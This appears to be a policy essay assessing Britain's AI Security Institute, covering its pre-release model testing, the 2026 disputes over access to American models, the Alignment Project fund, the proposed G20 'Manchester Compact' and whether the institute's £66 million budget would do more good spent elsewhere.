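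*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits Britain's AI Security Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use the institute's free testing software, Inspect. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

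The institute's clearest influence is on its own government. In November 2026 it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham quoted the letter to MPs when he called for an international agreement. Much of this benefit stays in Britain, because ministers can take advice from scientists who have tested the models and don't work for the companies selling them.

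The evidence on firms and jobs is weaker. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that an "ecosystem" around the institute and the 2023 Bletchley Park summit created 12,500 jobs. That figure appears to be Frontier's count of everyone working in British AI assurance. Frontier's contract ended in March 2024, only four months after the institute opened, so most of those jobs must have existed already.

### Could the access survive a dispute?

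Britain's early access came under threat twice in September 2026. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from pre-release testing. Britain had signed a cooperation agreement with the company in February 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*, but the institute still didn't get the model. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had received it.

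Later that month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes an American official saying this was the policy for every new frontier model because "they're American companies".

Access returned after 17 days. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited talks with the US government and developers, some of them at a gathering hosted by King Charles in Scotland. The institute was soon testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the government didn't list every model it had received. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that Narayan was confident the institute could test the latest models, but acknowledged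 that a country relying on foreign technology can't assume any arrangement is permanent.

Because Britain has agreements with several developers, it would probably still have access to advanced models if one developer refused. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days before Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Britain would probably lose access in a long dispute with the US government, which can put pressure on all the American developers at once. This includes Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American owner.

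MPs want stronger guarantees of access to AI models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of legal power to demand models as one of ten gaps in Britain's protection against AI risks. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* warns that turning the AI Security Institute into a regulator would threaten its status as a trusted technical body. Parliament could avoid that by giving the power to a separate regulator and keeping the AI Security Institute as its adviser.

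A law still might not help against the US government. If Britain banned the sale of untested models while the United States forbade developers to share their models for testing there, the developers would have to stay out of Britain. British hospitals and banks would lose access to the models, while the developers would lose only a small part of their sales.

The institute can do some of its work without developers' permission. It can test any model after release, though by then it is too late to prevent early harm. It can also download open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to run. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and the MPs expect them to spread quickly because they cost little.

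Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to rely less on early access. They suggest that it could help set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and that UKAS could then certify British firms that meet them. They also suggest research with ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk science, on ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do. Certification looks promising because the British government would be the customer, so the US government couldn't easily take the market away. Promoting Inspect would do less for British firms in particular, since foreign testers can use it for free.

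### The Alignment Project

The institute also runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended. The fund is worth over £27 million, and its first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's February 2026 announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Researchers also receive computing power and advice from the institute's scientists. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the money. Other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR and Australia's AI safety institute.

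Research of this kind is a much better investment for a middle power when others share the cost. Suppose a project costs £450,000 and Britain receives 2.4 per cent of the worldwide benefit, as in the earlier example. If Britain pays the whole cost, the project must produce nearly £19 million in worldwide benefits for Britain to break even. If others pay half, that figure falls to about £9.4 million.

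A drawback of this funding is that OpenAI and Anthropic are helping to pay for a programme run by the institute that tests their models. The grants go to outside researchers, so the companies aren't paying for their own tests. But a quarrel with OpenAI could cost the fund a fifth of its money, which gives the institute a reason to avoid one.

The project has given Britain some influence over what researchers in eight countries study. It is too early to expect much else, as the first grants are less than ten months old. Narayan defended the spending by calling trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption", but the 47-country survey found that use had risen while trust fell. The better justification is that alignment research might prevent accidents in Britain, even if the developers who apply it are based elsewhere.

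### The Manchester Compact

Burnham hopes that the G20 will sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain hosts its summit in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine, and stay out of the hands of criminals.

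Independent checks could bring Britain business as well as safety. If other countries began to require them, British testers who already knew the institute's methods would have a head start. So far, the Compact has only attracted attention. Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament on 27 November that the government would publish its full G20 priorities after the group's next summit, in Miami.

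Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The G20 can act without the United States. Its other members adopted a declaration in Johannesburg in 2025 after the United States stayed away, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. But a Compact without the United States would leave out the government with the most power over leading developers.

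Britain also wants other countries to accept checks that its own law doesn't require. The ten gaps the MPs identified include independent verification and compulsory incident reporting, both of which Burnham wants in the Compact. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. In October Narayan promised to consider stronger protections, but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Waiting avoids the real risk that strict rules in Britain alone would lead companies to release their products elsewhere first, but it also makes Britain's proposal less persuasive.

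Working with developers may achieve more than asking governments to sign declarations, because developers might adopt a useful method even if their government refuses to sign. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute offers to work with developers on good practice that could later become formal standards, and says it isn't trying to impose requirements.

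### Where should a middle power specialise?

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues against campaigns like the Compact. He thinks safety advocates use middle powers to try to change how American and Chinese companies develop AI. In his view, this no longer works. Europe could introduce its data protection rules while few politicians were paying attention, but now a developer that finds an AI rule too burdensome can ask the White House for help. These campaigns also make AI safety look like a foreign imposition to Americans, and like a sacrifice of the national interest to voters at home.

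Leicht would rather see middle powers defend themselves against criminals who misuse AI and stop losing income to American developers. This fits the evidence on spillovers, since a country keeps most of the benefit of its own defences. But defences at home can't protect anyone if an AI system escapes human control altogether. Britain's institute has also already got foreign developers to fix weaknesses it found, without a treaty or a law. Leicht's argument is therefore strong against treaties and foreign regulation but weak against tests that developers agree to.

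States outside the lead could also compete on how well they use AI. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a guest article published by RUSI, argues that a model close to the leading ones is good enough for most factories and hospitals. It says Britain and Canada should therefore concentrate on deploying AI, with safety as "the tracks on which it progresses". It proposes a partnership between them with shared purchasing and standards, joint testing of civilian and military systems, and staff exchanges. A certificate that both countries accepted would give firms a larger market, and Canada could use British testers instead of building all its testing capacity itself.

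The best counterargument is that countries such as India and the United Arab Emirates adopted AI quickly without being founding members of the safety institutes' network. The United States and China can also deploy AI widely. Canada, too, has given safety only a supporting role. Its Sovereign AI Compute Strategy is worth £1.1 billion, about 17 times the British institute's annual funding. At Davos, Prime Minister Mark Carney called for democracies to cooperate and gave independence from great powers and large technology companies as his reason.

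Brookings recommends concentrating on uses where buyers care more about reliability, security and control than about price, such as power grids, railways and hospitals. China installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so other countries would struggle to compete on cost. Brookings wants governments to create a market by promising to buy. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so 1 per cent would be €20 billion, twice the maximum that the EU and its members plan to put into a network of large AI computing centres. Early orders would also give firms data from real use.

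Taxpayers would bear some of the cost. If the chosen systems cost 20 per cent more than the alternatives, €20 billion of purchases would include about €3.3 billion of extra spending. Not all of these sales would depend on safety. A railway might reject a Chinese control system because Beijing could interfere with it, even if it rarely failed. A Japanese supplier could then win the contract because the railway trusts Japan. Investment in reliability would matter more if the other bidders also came from countries the railway trusted.

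Brookings thinks Japan is well placed in this market because of its experience with factories and robots. Japan's Noetra project, backed by 44 companies and organisations, is developing models for machines that work in the physical world. South Korea produced eight notable AI models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. The Japanese and South Korean projects mainly aim to build capable models at home. Brookings expects Japanese products to sell because of their reliability, but that doesn't show that either government has chosen safety as a source of advantage.

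*The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, rejects the idea of a race. About two-thirds of world trade in manufactured goods consists of components, so a country can prosper by making one part that others need. The essay advises each government to work out where it is strong and where it depends on others, then use public purchasing and competition law to improve its position. Britain's strengths include research, finance and experience of regulation, but its government funds research without arranging for public bodies to use the results.

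Britain could provide testing in these supply chains, but a supplier has bargaining power only if customers can't easily do without it. Chipmakers depend on European machines for printing circuits onto silicon. AI developers may not depend on British testing in the same way, since Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without a British test.

### The same money spent elsewhere

The table compares other things Britain could buy with the institute's £66 million a year. The number of students is based on £60,000 a year for each, and the entry for the joint project is based on a total cost of $300 billion.

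| Use of £66 million | What it would buy | Would the benefit stay in Britain? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | The best-funded government testing body | Advice to ministers mostly would; fixes to models mostly wouldn't |
| Computing power | 6% of Britain's £1.1 billion AI hardware plan | Mostly, if British users get priority |
| A joint project to build AI | About 0.03% of the cost | Only in proportion to Britain's share |
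| Skills | Support for 1,100 students for a year | Only if they stay |
| Adoption | Help for public services and small firms | Mostly |

The institute's budget is too small to make much difference if spent on computing power instead. The EU hopes to build up to seven AI "gigafactories" with €30 billion of public and private money, or more than €4 billion each. Britain has committed £1.6 billion to its own AI firms and hardware, and redirecting a year of the institute's budget would increase that by only about 4 per cent.

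A joint effort to build industrial AI would cost far more. Brookings expects it to need several hundred billion dollars over several years, much more than existing European government programmes can provide. The effort would also remain exposed to American pressure, since even Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) suggests that Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI Fund could instead back open-source projects with European and Commonwealth partners. If Washington cut off access again, a model that British institutions can run themselves would offer protection that safety testing does not.

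Training people is affordable, but they may leave. Chatham House gives the example of DeepMind, which grew out of Britain's research system before Google bought it for around $500 million in 2014. Talented researchers then moved to the United States or left British universities for companies. The institute helps keep skilled people in Britain by attracting them into government, even though private employers pay more.

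The strongest alternative use of the money is AI adoption. In two government pilots, advanced AI helped staff find and address more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in public systems. The government's vulnerability-monitoring service also cut the time to fix weaknesses from 50 days to eight. Both improvements directly benefit the British public, although Narayan didn't say how much AI contributed to the faster fixes.

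The MPs' committee cites OECD estimates that imply AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output. A £66 million adoption programme would need to produce less than 0.2 per cent of that gain to cover its cost. The institute would also cover its cost if its work made AI dependable enough to produce the same amount. An adoption programme can produce gains more directly, for example by helping a hospital install a working system, but the institute is more likely to find a fault that would force the hospital to switch the system off.
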